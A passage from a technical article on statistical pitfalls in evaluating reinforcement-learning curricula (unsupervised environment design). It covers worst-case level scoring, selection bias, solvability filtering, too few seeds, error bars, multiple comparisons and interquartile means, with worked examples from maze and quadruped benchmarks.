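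SFL, which Rutherford and colleagues had tuned separately for each of these domains, lost its Minigrid lead in 2025. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, by Monette, Letcher and colleagues, applied the same protocol to ten runs per method. (Three of them, including Rutherford, had also worked on *No Regrets*.) Their method, NCC, gives each level in a buffer a probability and uses gradient ascent to raise the probabilities of high-scoring levels, with an extra term that keeps the probability from concentrating on one level. With true regret as the score, which is available in Minigrid, NCC strongly outperformed every other method on the worst levels, including SFL. This counts against reading the 2024 result as showing that learnability is a better score than regret, although the two methods are not equally practical, because NCC had information that SFL did not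 use.

Monette and colleagues left out single-agent JaxNav because they considered its results "highly saturated". In XLand-Minigrid and in Craftax, a more complex game environment, their worst-case results roughly matched those of the ordinary evaluation. Across these studies, the worst-case test gives different results from the ordinary evaluation mainly where agents already solve nearly every level on average.

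### Lucky and unlucky levels

Step 4 of the protocol is needed even though the agent has already played ten episodes on each level in step 2. A level can rank among the worst because it is hard or because the agent was unlucky there, so an average of the lowest solve rates from step 2 would include the effect of bad luck.

Gilewicz and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 2,000 levels on which the agent's true success rate is always 0.5, with four episodes per level. No level is harder than any other, so the worst quarter should score 0.5. If the same episodes both rank and score the levels, it scores 0.19. The binomial distribution gives the same figure. By chance, the agent fails all four episodes on 1/16 of levels and succeeds exactly once on 4/16. The apparent worst quarter therefore contains all the levels with no success (6.25% of the total) and enough levels with one success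 to fill the remaining 18.75%:

$$\frac{0.0625 \times 0 + 0.1875 \times 0.25}{0.25} = 0.1875.$$

More episodes help less when α is small. With ten episodes per level, the same calculation gives 0.30 for the worst quarter but only 0.09 for the worst 1%.

This bias can also rank agents in the wrong order, because it lowers the scores only of inconsistent agents. Suppose a second agent always solves 80% of levels and never solves the other 20%. Luck plays no part in its results, so its measured score on the worst quarter of levels is correct, at 0.20. The agent with a success rate of 0.5 on every level scores 0.19 and would rank below it, although its true score is 0.50.

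The fix is to score the chosen levels on new episodes, so that the luck that affected the choice doesn't also affect the score. Rutherford and colleagues run the agent again to do this. Gilewicz and colleagues use cross-fitting, which needs no extra run after the ranking. They have each agent play every level in two separate passes of four episodes, rank the levels on the first pass, and score the lowest quarter on the second. They then swap the passes and average the two results. In their simulation, the cross-fitted score is 0.49.

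New episodes remove the luck from the score but not from the ranking, and this leaves an error in the opposite direction. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 0.1 on a quarter of levels and 0.9 on the rest, and a single episode ranks them. The agent fails on 0.25 × 0.9 = 22.5% of all levels because they are hard, and on 0.75 × 0.1 = 7.5% because it slips on an easy one. That makes 30% failures, all tied, and the experimenter has to pick the "worst quarter" from among them. Three-quarters of the picks will be hard levels and one quarter easy ones, so the re-scored average is

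$$0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.30,$$

three times the true value of 0.10. The agent looks more robust than it is because easy levels have taken the place of hard ones.

The table works out both versions of the score for several cases, assuming a very large sample of levels.

| Agent's true success rate | Levels scored | Ranking episodes per level | Same episodes | True value | New episodes |
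| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 everywhere | Worst 25% | 4 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 everywhere | Worst 1% | 10 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 on a quarter, 0.9 on the rest | Worst 25% | 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 on a quarter, 0.9 on the rest | Worst 25% | 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 on 1%, 0.95 on the rest | Worst 1% | 10 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The last row resembles the conditions in *No Regrets*, with ten ranking episodes and an agent that solves most levels. Its remaining error is 0.07, which is acceptable when the gap between methods is large but a problem when it is small.

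Scoring the selected levels on the same episodes used to rank them gives, on average, a result at or below the true mean of the worst quarter, because the selection favours levels where the agent was unlucky. Scoring them on new episodes gives, on average, a result at or above it, because no other quarter of the levels has a lower true mean. Publishing both scores would therefore bracket the true value on average, and would require no episodes beyond the new ones, because the ranking episodes already exist.

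In the quadruped results for W01-TEK at difficulty 0.25, ranking barely separated hard terrains from easy ones. Eight of the fourteen methods have a cross-fitted worst-quarter score at least as high as their overall mean, which a true worst quarter cannot beat. For example, DR-mixed, which trains on random terrain of mixed difficulty, gets 90.3% on its supposed worst quarter and 89.9% overall. Four episodes may be too few to pick out the hard terrains, but there are also likely few hard ones at this setting. ACCEL-grow succeeds in 91.2% of episodes on this terrain and in only 93.4% on flat ground, so most of its failures have little to do with the terrain.

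### Comparing methods on the same levels

Each agent is tested on its own worst levels, so two methods' scores come from different sets of levels. This is right for claims about robustness, because agents can have different weaknesses. But a method with a higher score isn't necessarily better on the levels where the other method does worst.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 levels. Agent A always fails levels 1 to 5 and always solves the rest. Agent B solves levels 1 to 10 only 10% of the time and always solves the rest. B scores higher on the worst 5% of levels (0.1 against 0), but A has the higher mean (0.95 against 0.91) and always solves levels 6 to 10, which B fails 90% of the time. Anyone who cares only about the worst case should prefer B, but most readers would want to know about levels 6 to 10 before choosing.

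Rutherford and colleagues therefore add a level-by-level "domination" comparison on the full sample. They average each method's solve rate on each level over its training runs and plot the results as a heatmap. A cell's horizontal position is SFL's solve rate, its vertical position is the rival method's, and its brightness shows how many levels fall there. Levels that both methods solve equally often lie on the diagonal, with those that both always solve in the top right corner. Levels that only SFL solves are in the bottom right.

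In single-agent JaxNav, the top right corner is bright for every rival, and the bottom right is generally brighter than the top left. SFL therefore does better on more of the levels where the methods differ, but "domination" overstates its lead because each rival also does better on some. In Minigrid, nearly all the levels fall in the top right corner, and SFL's advantage is slight.

Averaging over runs before comparing levels can hide failures that CVaR catches. If ten runs of one method each always fail a different 1% of levels and solve the rest, each run scores 0 on its own worst 1%, and so does the method. In the heatmap, the method has a 90% solve rate on each of those levels because the other nine runs solve it. The heatmap describes the method's typical agent on a given level, but the score for each run is more useful to someone who trains one agent and deploys it.

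Chance also scatters levels away from the diagonal. Gilewicz and colleagues pool 40 episodes per level for each method (five runs, two passes, four episodes). If two identical policies each succeed half the time on a level, their measured solve rates will differ by about 9 percentage points on average. They will tie on only about 9% of such levels, and each will score higher on about 45%. The quadruped benchmark therefore prints the average absolute difference alongside the value that chance alone would produce. That value accounts only for randomness within episodes, so the difference between two equally good methods can still exceed it if their five training runs happened to turn out differently.

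Luck within episodes could explain the spread of levels in the JaxNav heatmaps, but it should scatter them evenly to both sides. The heatmaps are lopsided, which is evidence of a real difference between the trained agents even without a noise reference.

### Which levels have a solution?

The protocol depends on removing impossible levels. If they make up a tenth of the sample, every agent scores 0 at any α up to 10%, and no agent can score above 0.5 at α = 20%. Random generators may well produce that many. During SFL training, the median success rate on freshly drawn levels was 0.99 but the mean was 0.69, so failures are concentrated on a minority of levels. Impossible levels could account for up to 31% of those draws.

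Mazes are easy to check for solvability, because a program can search the whole grid for a route from start to goal. But the agent sees only the 5×5 cells in front of it and has a limited number of steps, so even in a solvable maze it may explore sensibly and still run out of time. A low worst-case score can therefore reflect the limits of the task as well as a fault in the agent.

The check is weaker with several robots. For multi-robot JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues confirm that each robot has a path of its own. The robots are 0.5 metres wide and a grid cell is 1 metre wide, so two robots that meet head-on in a one-cell corridor have no room to spare and may be unable to follow their paths at the same time.

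Filtering out unsolvable levels also changes what the test measures. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), each training problem pairs a level with a task, and extremely few random pairs are solvable. When level and task are drawn independently, a pair is more often solvable if the task has fewer transitions and the level has more rooms, because the level is then more likely to contain the objects the task refers to. Filtering such a sample would leave mostly simple tasks in large levels, and the "worst 1%" would be the worst of those. Random mazes have a milder version of the same problem, since dense mazes are more likely to be blocked and therefore removed.

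No program can certify that a terrain is passable for a walking robot. In this benchmark, whether a terrain is solvable also varies by episode, because the robot receives new movement commands each time and some involve so much turning that it ends up too close to its start. Gilewicz and colleagues calculate that if the robots followed their commands perfectly, Go1 and Go2 would cover the required distance in about 70% of cases, and Spot in 62%.

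In place of a solver, Gilewicz and colleagues call a terrain solvable if any run of any method succeeded on it at least once in one pass, then compute success on those terrains from the other pass. With 14 methods, five runs per method and four episodes per run, this gives 280 attempts per terrain. The definition weakens worst-case testing because it excludes terrains that are possible but that no current method can handle. A new method that crossed them would also enlarge the solvable set and so change every other method's score. They therefore treat success rates as comparable only within one robot.

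### When almost every level is too hard

A worst-case score can't rank the methods on Go2, Barkour and Spot, because no method passes more than 5.0% of full-difficulty terrains. A method's worst-case score cannot exceed its mean, so all the scores fall between 0 and 5.0%, and in practice the range is narrower.

ACCEL has the best mean on Go2, at 4.4%, and a cross-fitted worst-quarter score of 2.1%. The 2.1% is roughly how often ACCEL succeeds on a terrain where it failed all four ranking episodes, because four episodes are too few to identify the worst quarter at this success rate. At most 4 × 4.4% = 17.6% of terrains can have a recorded success. The other 82% or more are tied at zero, and the "worst" 25% is an arbitrary selection from them.

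The true figure is probably close to zero for every method. Restricting the test to terrains that some run has passed raises ACCEL's mean on Go2 from 4.4% to 8.6%, which implies that all 280 attempts failed on about half of the terrains. Any quarter of the terrains chosen from that half would give every method a score of zero. Barkour is similar, with the same restriction raising Terrain-CL from 5.0% to 8.8%.

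A worst-quarter score can separate methods with similar means, but only if the evaluator samples terrain that is neither too easy nor too hard for the robot. With W01-TEK at full difficulty, SFL and ACCEL-SFL (an ACCEL variant that scores levels by learnability) succeed on 40.3% and 40.5% of terrains. On the worst quarter, they succeed on 18.3% and 23.6%, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.9 points over five runs. At difficulty 0.25, nearly all terrain is easy for the same robot, so the worst-quarter score adds almost no information beyond the mean.

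### The worst of the familiar

In *No Regrets*, the test levels come from the same random generator as the training levels. The test measures whether an agent does badly on some levels of the kind it trained on, so it can't support a claim about transfer to new kinds of level.

At α = 1%, the imaginary opponent can make a rare type of level 100 times as common, but it can't introduce one that the generator never draws. Rare types also have little effect on the score. A type that turns up once in 10,000 draws has a 63% chance of appearing in the sample. If it appears once among the 100 worst levels, even total failure on it lowers the score by at most 0.01.

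The quadruped results show that a method can do better than another in the worst case on random terrain but worse on structured terrain. On every robot except Spot, every method in the top group for the worst quarter of random terrain at difficulty 0.25 is also in the top group for the mean. On Barkour, Terrain-CL succeeds on 51.9% of its worst quarter and SFL on 19.4% of its own, yet SFL is slightly ahead on the held-out suite.

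However, the procedure can also use levels that don't come from the training generator. An experimenter could draw 10,000 perfect mazes or 10,000 staircases, rank them for each agent, and test the agent again on its worst 1% using new episodes. This would look for each agent's weaknesses on levels unlike those in training.

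## Too few random seeds

Most of the scores compared so far are averages over five or ten training runs that differ only in their seed. With so few runs, one bad run can move the average a long way.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times with identical settings on a simulated running robot, split the runs into two groups of five, and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. An experimenter with five runs per method could therefore report a clear winner between two identical methods. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one split doesn't show how often that would happen.

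### Why identical runs diverge

The seed fixes the network's starting weights, the agent's random actions and the levels the generator draws. A reinforcement-learning agent also collects its own training data, so early differences can grow. An agent that happens to reach the goal of a maze early has a reward to learn from and then reaches more goals, while one that keeps missing the goal learns very little from the same number of steps.

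A curriculum adds another feedback loop, because the agent's early results determine which levels score highly enough to enter the buffer, and the buffer determines what the agent practises next. ACCEL can prolong the effect of an early chance result, because many of its new levels are edited copies of levels the agent has already replayed.

*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), for example, trained PAIRED on a car-racing task and found that the generator settled early on tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist couldn't. The protagonist never recovered. After 5 million steps it still failed on simple round tracks, although the antagonist used the same learning algorithm on the same tracks and drove them easily.

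A curriculum could also make results vary less between runs, because an agent that starts slowly would get levels it can learn from. The quadruped results allow a rough check of this, since DR and robust PLR draw new levels from the same uniform generator. The table gives Gilewicz and colleagues' success rates on random terrain at difficulty 0.25, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Robot | DR | Robust PLR |
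| --- | --- | --- |
| W01-TEK | 84.5 ± 2.4% | 86.9 ± 1.4% |
| Go1 | 34.9 ± 4.0% | 45.9 ± 3.8% |
| Go2 | 20.0 ± 8.7% | 23.7 ± 1.0% |
| Barkour | 20.9 ± 0.9% | 33.5 ± 4.4% |
| Spot | 14.9 ± 0.2% | 14.3 ± 1.4% |

With replay, the spread across runs is much larger on Barkour and Spot and much smaller on Go2, where some runs never learn to walk. The differences on W01-TEK and Go1 are too small to interpret. A standard deviation from five runs is a poor estimate, since the true value could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. So a curriculum may add variance, but in these results it doesn't always do so.

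### Four kinds of error bar

Suppose five runs of a method score 0.52, 0.58, 0.60, 0.63 and 0.72. Their mean is 0.61, and an author could draw any of four kinds of error bar around it.

| Error bar | How to compute it | Range here | With more runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation | s, the typical distance of a run from the mean | 0.54 to 0.68 | Stays about the same |
| Standard error | s/√n, the uncertainty of the mean | 0.58 to 0.64 | Shrinks |
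| 95% confidence interval | mean ± t × s/√n, with t = 2.78 for five runs | 0.52 to 0.70 | Shrinks |
| Min-max range | Lowest and highest run | 0.52 to 0.72 | Widens |

All four appear in UED papers. Gilewicz and colleagues report standard deviations in their tables and shade the min-max range around their training curves. The 2021 replay paper by Jiang and colleagues gives standard errors, and *Beyond Fixed Tasks* gives 95% confidence intervals. Mediratta and colleagues show the same car-racing results with standard deviations in a chart and standard errors in a table. With ten runs, the standard deviations are about three times as large as the standard errors.

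One of their captions, for a table of maze results, also appears to mislabel standard errors as standard deviations. Several entries have an error equal to the mean, such as 0.2 ± 0.2 and 0.03 ± 0.03. If one run out of five scores x and the others score 0, the mean and the standard error are both x/5, while the standard deviation is more than twice as large. These entries therefore probably come from mazes that only one run ever solved.

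Standard error bars are the easiest to misread because they are the smallest. With five runs, a bar of one standard error on each side contains the true mean only about 63% of the time, even if scores are normally distributed. When two such bars just touch, a t-test gives p ≈ 0.20, which is weak evidence of a difference, whereas two 95% confidence intervals that just touch give p ≈ 0.004.

The right error bar depends on the question. Someone comparing methods needs the uncertainty of the mean, for which *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) recommends confidence intervals. Someone who will train one agent and deploy it needs the spread of individual runs. For this, the paper recommends tolerance intervals, which contain a stated share of all runs with a stated level of confidence.

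### How many runs does a comparison need?

Let d be the true gap between two methods, σ the standard deviation of each method's runs, and n the number of runs per method. The measured gap has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level requires the measured gap to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of clearing that threshold, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting d equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

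$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{d^2}.$$

With a standard deviation of 0.05, detecting a gap of 0.10 takes about 4 runs per method, and detecting a gap of 0.03 takes about 44. In *minimax*, robust PLR and ACCEL differed by 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Detecting a true gap that small would take about 64 runs per method, and *minimax* used ten.

The formula treats σ as known, but a t-test estimates it from the same runs, so it needs somewhat more of them when n is small. In the example with a gap of 0.10, a t-test has only about a 65% chance of detecting the difference with four runs per method and 79% with five. Six runs bring it above 80%. At 44 runs, the correction is about one extra run. With five runs per method, a t-test can reliably detect only gaps of at least about two standard deviations, and with ten runs, about 1.3.

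Small experiments also exaggerate the differences they detect. With the same true gap of 0.03 and five runs per method, the t-test detects the gap about 13% of the time. If both methods show a standard deviation of 0.05, the measured gap must reach 0.073 to be significant, which is more than twice the true value. If researchers mainly publish significant wins from five-seed experiments, the literature will therefore include inflated gains.

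Planning a larger experiment requires an estimate of σ. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) work through this kind of power analysis for deep reinforcement learning in *How Many Random Seeds?* and warn that a small pilot study can underestimate σ. Because the required n depends on σ², an error in σ leads to a proportionally larger error in n. If the 0.05 in the example came from five pilot runs, the required n for detecting a gap of 0.03 could be from 16 to about 370.

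Experimenters should also fix the number of seeds in advance. Adding seeds until the difference becomes significant raises the false-positive rate above 5%, because each repeated test is another chance of a false positive.

### Single mazes with five seeds

In one maze experiment, Mediratta and colleagues report solve rates on Labyrinth of 0.73 ± 0.18 for ACCEL and 0.46 ± 0.23 for PAIRED, with standard errors over five seeds. The gap of 0.27 is smaller than its standard error, √(0.18² + 0.23²) = 0.29. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is −0.41 to 0.95, with p ≈ 0.38. The paper prints both scores in bold, as joint best.

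The five runs behind each mean must differ widely. Multiplying the standard errors by √5 gives standard deviations of about 0.40 and 0.51, and the largest possible value for five solve rates is 0.55. For example, runs scoring 0, 0, 0.3, 1 and 1 would produce PAIRED's 0.46 ± 0.23. With spreads this large, reliably detecting a true gap of 0.27 would take about 47 runs per method.

The result is much clearer when averaged over all twelve test mazes. ACCEL scores 0.61 ± 0.03 and PAIRED scores 0.21 ± 0.07 (p ≈ 0.003), a gap wide enough to detect with five seeds.

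There are too few seeds to compare ACCEL with the improved PAIRED that Mediratta and colleagues propose, which adds a bonus for more random choices by the generator and the agents. The improved PAIRED averages 0.52 ± 0.13. Its standard errors on single mazes are about as large as ACCEL's, but the standard error of its average is four times as large. This suggests that ACCEL's runs fail on different mazes, so the failures partly cancel, while a run of the improved PAIRED tends to do well or badly across all the mazes. The 95% interval for ACCEL's lead is −0.27 to 0.45. Mediratta and colleagues say that the improved PAIRED often matches ACCEL on very hard mazes, but its average score is equally consistent with a large deficit.

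*Beyond Fixed Tasks* also uses five seeds, with ten attempts per problem for each seed. The ten attempts measure how well one trained agent does, but not how much results vary between training runs. Suppose two of the five agents always solve a problem and the other three never do. Treating the 50 attempts as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.26 to 0.54 for the solve rate. Bootstrapping over the five agents gives 0.0 to 0.8.

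When runs are all-or-nothing like this, five per method can establish only extreme differences on a single problem. If one method solves the problem in none of its five runs and the other solves it in four, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.048. If the first method solves it in one run, p is 0.21. This limit doesn't affect the paper's main comparison, because in its default setting DR solves almost nothing while the replay methods do well.

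### How a collapsed run can join the top group

On W01-TEK at difficulty 0.25 in the quadruped benchmark, ACCEL-grow leads with 91.2 ± 0.4%. DR-easy scores 90.2 ± 0.7% and is outside the top group, while PAIRED+BiBC scores 70.3 ± 26.4% and is in it. This looks like a mistake, but Gilewicz and colleagues point out the case themselves.

A method drops out only if Welch's t-test finds it significantly worse than the leader. For two methods with means x̄₁ and x̄₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and n runs each, the test computes

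$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{a+b}}, \qquad \nu = \frac{(n-1)(a+b)^2}{a^2+b^2}, \qquad a = \frac{s_1^2}{n},\; b = \frac{s_2^2}{n}.$$

The degrees of freedom, ν, determine how large t must be for significance. With five runs each, ν lies between 4 and 8. Recomputing both tests from the rounded scores gives:

| Compared with ACCEL-grow | Gap (points) | Standard error of the gap | t | ν | p | 95% interval for the gap |
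| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DR-easy | 1.0 | 0.36 | 2.77 | 6.4 | 0.03 | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| PAIRED+BiBC | 20.9 | 11.8 | 1.77 | 4.0 | 0.15 | −11.9 to 53.7 |

The arithmetic is right. The runs provide good evidence that DR-easy is slightly worse than the leader, but poor evidence about how much worse PAIRED+BiBC is. The lower end of the second interval implies a 103% success rate for PAIRED+BiBC, which is impossible, so a normal distribution fits these runs badly.

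One collapsed run probably explains the spread. Four runs at about 82% and one at about 23% would give 70.3 ± 26.4%. Another test in the study supports this reading. It makes one terrain feature steadily harder and records the largest magnitude the robot still passes half the time. On rough ground the test stops at 10 cm, and PAIRED+BiBC averages 8.0 ± 4.5 cm, which is what four runs at 10 cm and one at 0 cm would produce.

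If one run out of five scores x points below four equal ones, it lowers the mean by x/5 and gives the mean a standard error of x/5. For PAIRED+BiBC, x is about 59, so both are 11.8. The other four runs trail the leader by about 9.1 points, so t = (9.1 + 11.8)/11.8 = 1.77. A lower score on the fifth run would bring t closer to 1, further from significance. If the fifth run had also reached 82%, the gap to the leader would have been only about 9 points, but there would have been so little noise that PAIRED+BiBC would have dropped out of the top group.

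A rank-based test such as the Mann-Whitney test avoids this problem. If all five PAIRED+BiBC runs scored below all five ACCEL-grow runs, as they would in this reconstruction, it would give p = 0.008.

The same thing happens on Go2 at difficulty 0.25, where Terrain-CL leads with 34.1 ± 5.2%. SFL is in the top group with 22.0 ± 10.5%, while DR-mixed is outside it despite a higher score of 25.9 ± 1.6%. At difficulty 0.5, the top group grows to eight methods, which Gilewicz and colleagues attribute to runs that never learn to walk.

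They state that membership doesn't show that a method equals the best one, but readers choosing a method may still assume it does. A better rule for these readers would be to set a tolerable gap from the best method in advance, say 3 points, and recommend a method only if the 95% interval rules out a larger gap. On W01-TEK, DR-easy would pass and PAIRED+BiBC would fail.

Collapsed runs should also be counted separately, although five runs are too few to estimate the collapse rate precisely. One collapse in five runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 72%. A method that collapses in a fifth of runs will show no collapses in about a third of five-run experiments.

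### Fourteen methods at once

The 5% error rate applies to a single comparison. With fourteen methods, identifying each top group takes thirteen comparisons with the leader, and the quadruped study reports twenty top groups in its summary. Gilewicz and colleagues state that they don't correct for multiple comparisons.

If all fourteen methods were equally good and the thirteen tests were independent, each with a 5% error rate, there would be a 49% chance of at least one false difference. The actual problem is worse because the leader is chosen after the runs for having the highest measured mean, which is probably partly due to luck. A rough calculation for fourteen identical methods with five runs each suggests that about two of the other thirteen would fall outside the top group by chance, compared with the 0.65 expected from a 5% error rate.

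The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.0038 for thirteen comparisons. DR-easy, with p ≈ 0.03, would rejoin the top group on W01-TEK, and PAIRED+BiBC would stay in it. The correction reduces false exclusions but makes real differences harder to detect, so the top groups grow and become less informative unless the experimenter adds seeds. The sample-size rule becomes roughly n = 28σ²/d², which raises the 44 runs in the earlier example to about 77.

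How much to correct for multiple comparisons depends on the question. A researcher who planned in advance to test only whether robust PLR beats DR on random terrain at difficulty 0.25 has five comparisons, one per robot. The significance threshold is then 0.01, and the improvements on Go1 (p = 0.002) and Barkour (p = 0.003) are both significant. Searching all 91 pairs of methods on one robot would lower the threshold to about 0.0005, and neither improvement would be significant.

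Some of the quadruped differences are too large for the small number of seeds to matter. On Barkour at difficulty 0.25, Terrain-CL succeeds on 60.1 ± 1.8% of terrains and uniform DR on 20.9 ± 0.9%, a gap of more than 40 standard errors. More seeds would help most with the close comparisons. Outside the PAIRED family, a run takes 0.5 to 0.9 GPU-hours, so 44 runs each of two methods on one robot would take 44 to 79 GPU-hours.

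## Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

One collapsed run in five can lower a method's mean and widen its error bar so much that a t-test can't separate it from the top-scoring method. To make results depend less on single runs, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend reporting the interquartile mean (IQM), the performance profile and the probability of improvement, each with a stratified bootstrap interval. Some UED papers have adopted parts of this approach. JaxUED plots IQMs, and the quadruped benchmark uses IQMs, bootstrap intervals and probabilities of improvement for its totals over robots.

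### The four tools

The proposal was written for benchmarks such as Atari, where researchers train a separate agent on each of many games and express its score relative to a human player's. These scores have no fixed upper limit, so a few games can dominate the mean. The median, by contrast, can be too insensitive to individual scores. Google's *RLiable* (2021), the announcement of the accompanying software, points out that scores of zero on up to half the tasks leave the median unchanged.

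The IQM is a compromise between the two. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest, drop the bottom quarter and the top quarter, and average the rest:

$$\text{IQM} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=n/4+1}^{3n/4} x_{(i)}.$$

When the number of scores isn't a multiple of four, software commonly rounds down the number it drops from each end, so it drops one from each end of five scores and six from each end of 25.

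Suppose method A scores 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 1, and method B scores 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A's IQM is the average of 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, which is 0.80. B's is the average of 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, which is 0.675.

A performance profile keeps all the scores and plots, for each threshold τ, the share of them above it. With M tasks and N runs per task,

$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\,[x_{m,n} > \tau].$$

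At τ = 0.3 the profile is 0.75 for A and 1 for B, and at τ = 0.75 it is 0.63 for A and 0.25 for B. The mean, the IQM and the worst quarter can give different winners only if the curves cross, as they do here at τ = 0.6.

The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of the other on the same task, counting a tie as half a win, averaged over tasks. If each method's eight scores are eight runs on one task, A gets 41 wins from its 64 pairings with B, a probability of 0.64. The metric ignores the size of each win, so a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 0.9.

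The stratified bootstrap estimates how much any of these summaries would change if someone repeated the experiment:

1. For each task, draw N runs at random from the N actual runs, with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute the summary (the IQM, say) on the resampled scores.
3. Repeat both steps several thousand times.
4. Report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95% interval.

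"Stratified" means that the resampling happens within each task, so every task keeps its share of the data.

### What changed on Atari

The main case study in the 2021 paper is Atari 100k, a set of 26 games on which agents train only briefly. Agarwal and colleagues ran five published algorithms 100 times per game, whereas the original papers had used 5 to 20 runs. They then repeatedly sampled smaller sets of these runs to see how far a published median could have been from its expected value.

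In published results, CURL had a higher median score than an older method, DER (0.175 against 0.161, where 1 is human level). With 100 runs per game, the order reversed, with CURL at about 0.09 and DER at about 0.19. Chance explained only part of the reversal. Agarwal and colleagues traced most of the reported gains over DER, both for CURL and for another method, SUNRISE, to scoring rules that keep a maximum instead of the agent's final performance. A bootstrap interval would not have revealed this, because it is computed from the scores as given. They also found discrepancies with earlier comparisons on the full Atari benchmark, on Procgen (procedurally generated games) and on the DeepMind Control Suite (simulated robots).

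The argument for IQMs is weaker in UED than on Atari. A solve rate can't exceed 1, so no single maze can dominate the mean, and trimming mostly removes the failures.

### The IQM and robustness

Methods A and B show how far the summaries can disagree.

| Summary | A | B | Prefers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IQM | 0.80 | 0.675 | A |
| Median | 0.80 | 0.70 | A |
| Probability of beating the other | 0.64 | 0.36 | A |
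| Mean | 0.66 | 0.69 | B |
| Mean of the worst quarter | 0.05 | 0.55 | B |

A's two lowest scores could be anything from 0 to 0.7 without changing its IQM. If the eight numbers are solve rates on eight levels, A almost never solves two of them. If they are eight training runs, a quarter of A's runs are useless. In both cases, the IQM discards the scores needed to judge whether A is robust.

For all-or-nothing scores, there is a simple formula. If a share q of the scores are 0 and the rest are 1, the mean is 1 − q, while the IQM is

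$$\text{IQM} = 1.5 - 2q \quad \text{for } 0.25 \le q \le 0.75,$$

and is 1 below that range and 0 above it. A method that fails a quarter of the time therefore ties with one that never fails. Inside the range, the IQM moves twice as fast as the mean, so for scores like these it isn't even the steadier summary.

Real training runs can come close to this pattern. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO 100 times on a pendulum task, and about 30% of the runs failed. If the failures scored 0 and the rest all scored the same, the IQM would be 90% of a successful run's score and the mean 70%. Across 59 robot-control tasks and two algorithms, a normality test showed a significant departure from a normal distribution in about 68% of cases.

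Tanaka and Mahmood mainly object that papers report a bootstrap interval on the IQM as though it showed how much runs vary. That interval shrinks as runs accumulate, even if a third of them always fail. They propose reporting the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs, as a share of the possible range of scores. This suits solve rates, which always range from 0 to 1, but with five runs those percentiles are close to the worst and best run.

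Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) make the related objection in *Position* that anyone looking for algorithms that work reliably on every problem should use a metric that includes the lower tail, and they use the mean. The 2021 paper partly answers this in an appendix, which suggests the average of the lowest 25% of scores for readers who care about the hardest tasks. That average is 0.05 for A and 0.55 for B.

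An IQM can support the claim that one method scores better than another in the middle half of its results, but it can't show that the method is more robust, collapses less often or solves more levels on average. A paper that argues for minimax regret but reports only IQMs measures nearly the opposite of what it claims, because trimming removes the scores where regret is largest.

### Which scores get trimmed

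On Atari, each score comes from one run on one game. A UED run produces a score on every test level, so "the IQM" can refer to several different calculations. Suppose methods C and D each have four runs, all evaluated on the same four test levels. Every run of C always solves three levels and never solves the fourth. Three runs of D solve each level 90% of the time, and the other run solves nothing.

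| Calculation | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of all 16 scores | 0.75 | 0.675 |
| IQM of all 16 scores | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Average over levels, then IQM over runs | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Average over runs, then IQM over levels | 1.00 | 0.675 |

Pooling all the scores hides both C's unsolved level and D's failed run. Averaging over levels first keeps the unsolved level in the score but discards the failed run. Averaging over runs first does the reverse. C scores higher on two of the three IQMs and D scores higher on the other, although all three are computed from the same runs.

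The figure in JaxUED shows the "IQM of mean solve rate" over ten seeds, with error bars from the worst seed to the best. The wording suggests that Coward and colleagues averaged over levels first and then trimmed the seeds. If so, the score includes all the mazes but leaves out the two best and two worst runs. A reader can still spot a collapsed run from the error bars, but they don't show how uncertain the IQM is.

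Trimming seeds can change scores substantially in this benchmark. JaxUED's table of plain means gives PAIRED 0.17 ± 0.16 with the 25-wall limit, where ± is the standard deviation over ten runs. Eight runs near 0.09 and two near 0.48 would produce that result, and their IQM would be 0.09, about half the mean. Trimming would remove the two lucky runs, which may be what a reader wants. But the figure and the table show different quantities, so a reader can't combine them directly.

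Trimming levels has a different problem, because it can score each method on a different set of mazes. In the eight-maze results of 2021, DR's two lowest average scores are its zeros on the binary-tree mazes, Maze and Maze2, while robust PLR's are on Maze2 and Labyrinth. An IQM over levels would therefore drop both of DR's zeros, and it would exclude Maze from DR's score but not from robust PLR's. The resulting scores, 0.35 for DR and 0.63 for robust PLR, are close to the methods' means, so the trimming does little harm to this comparison.

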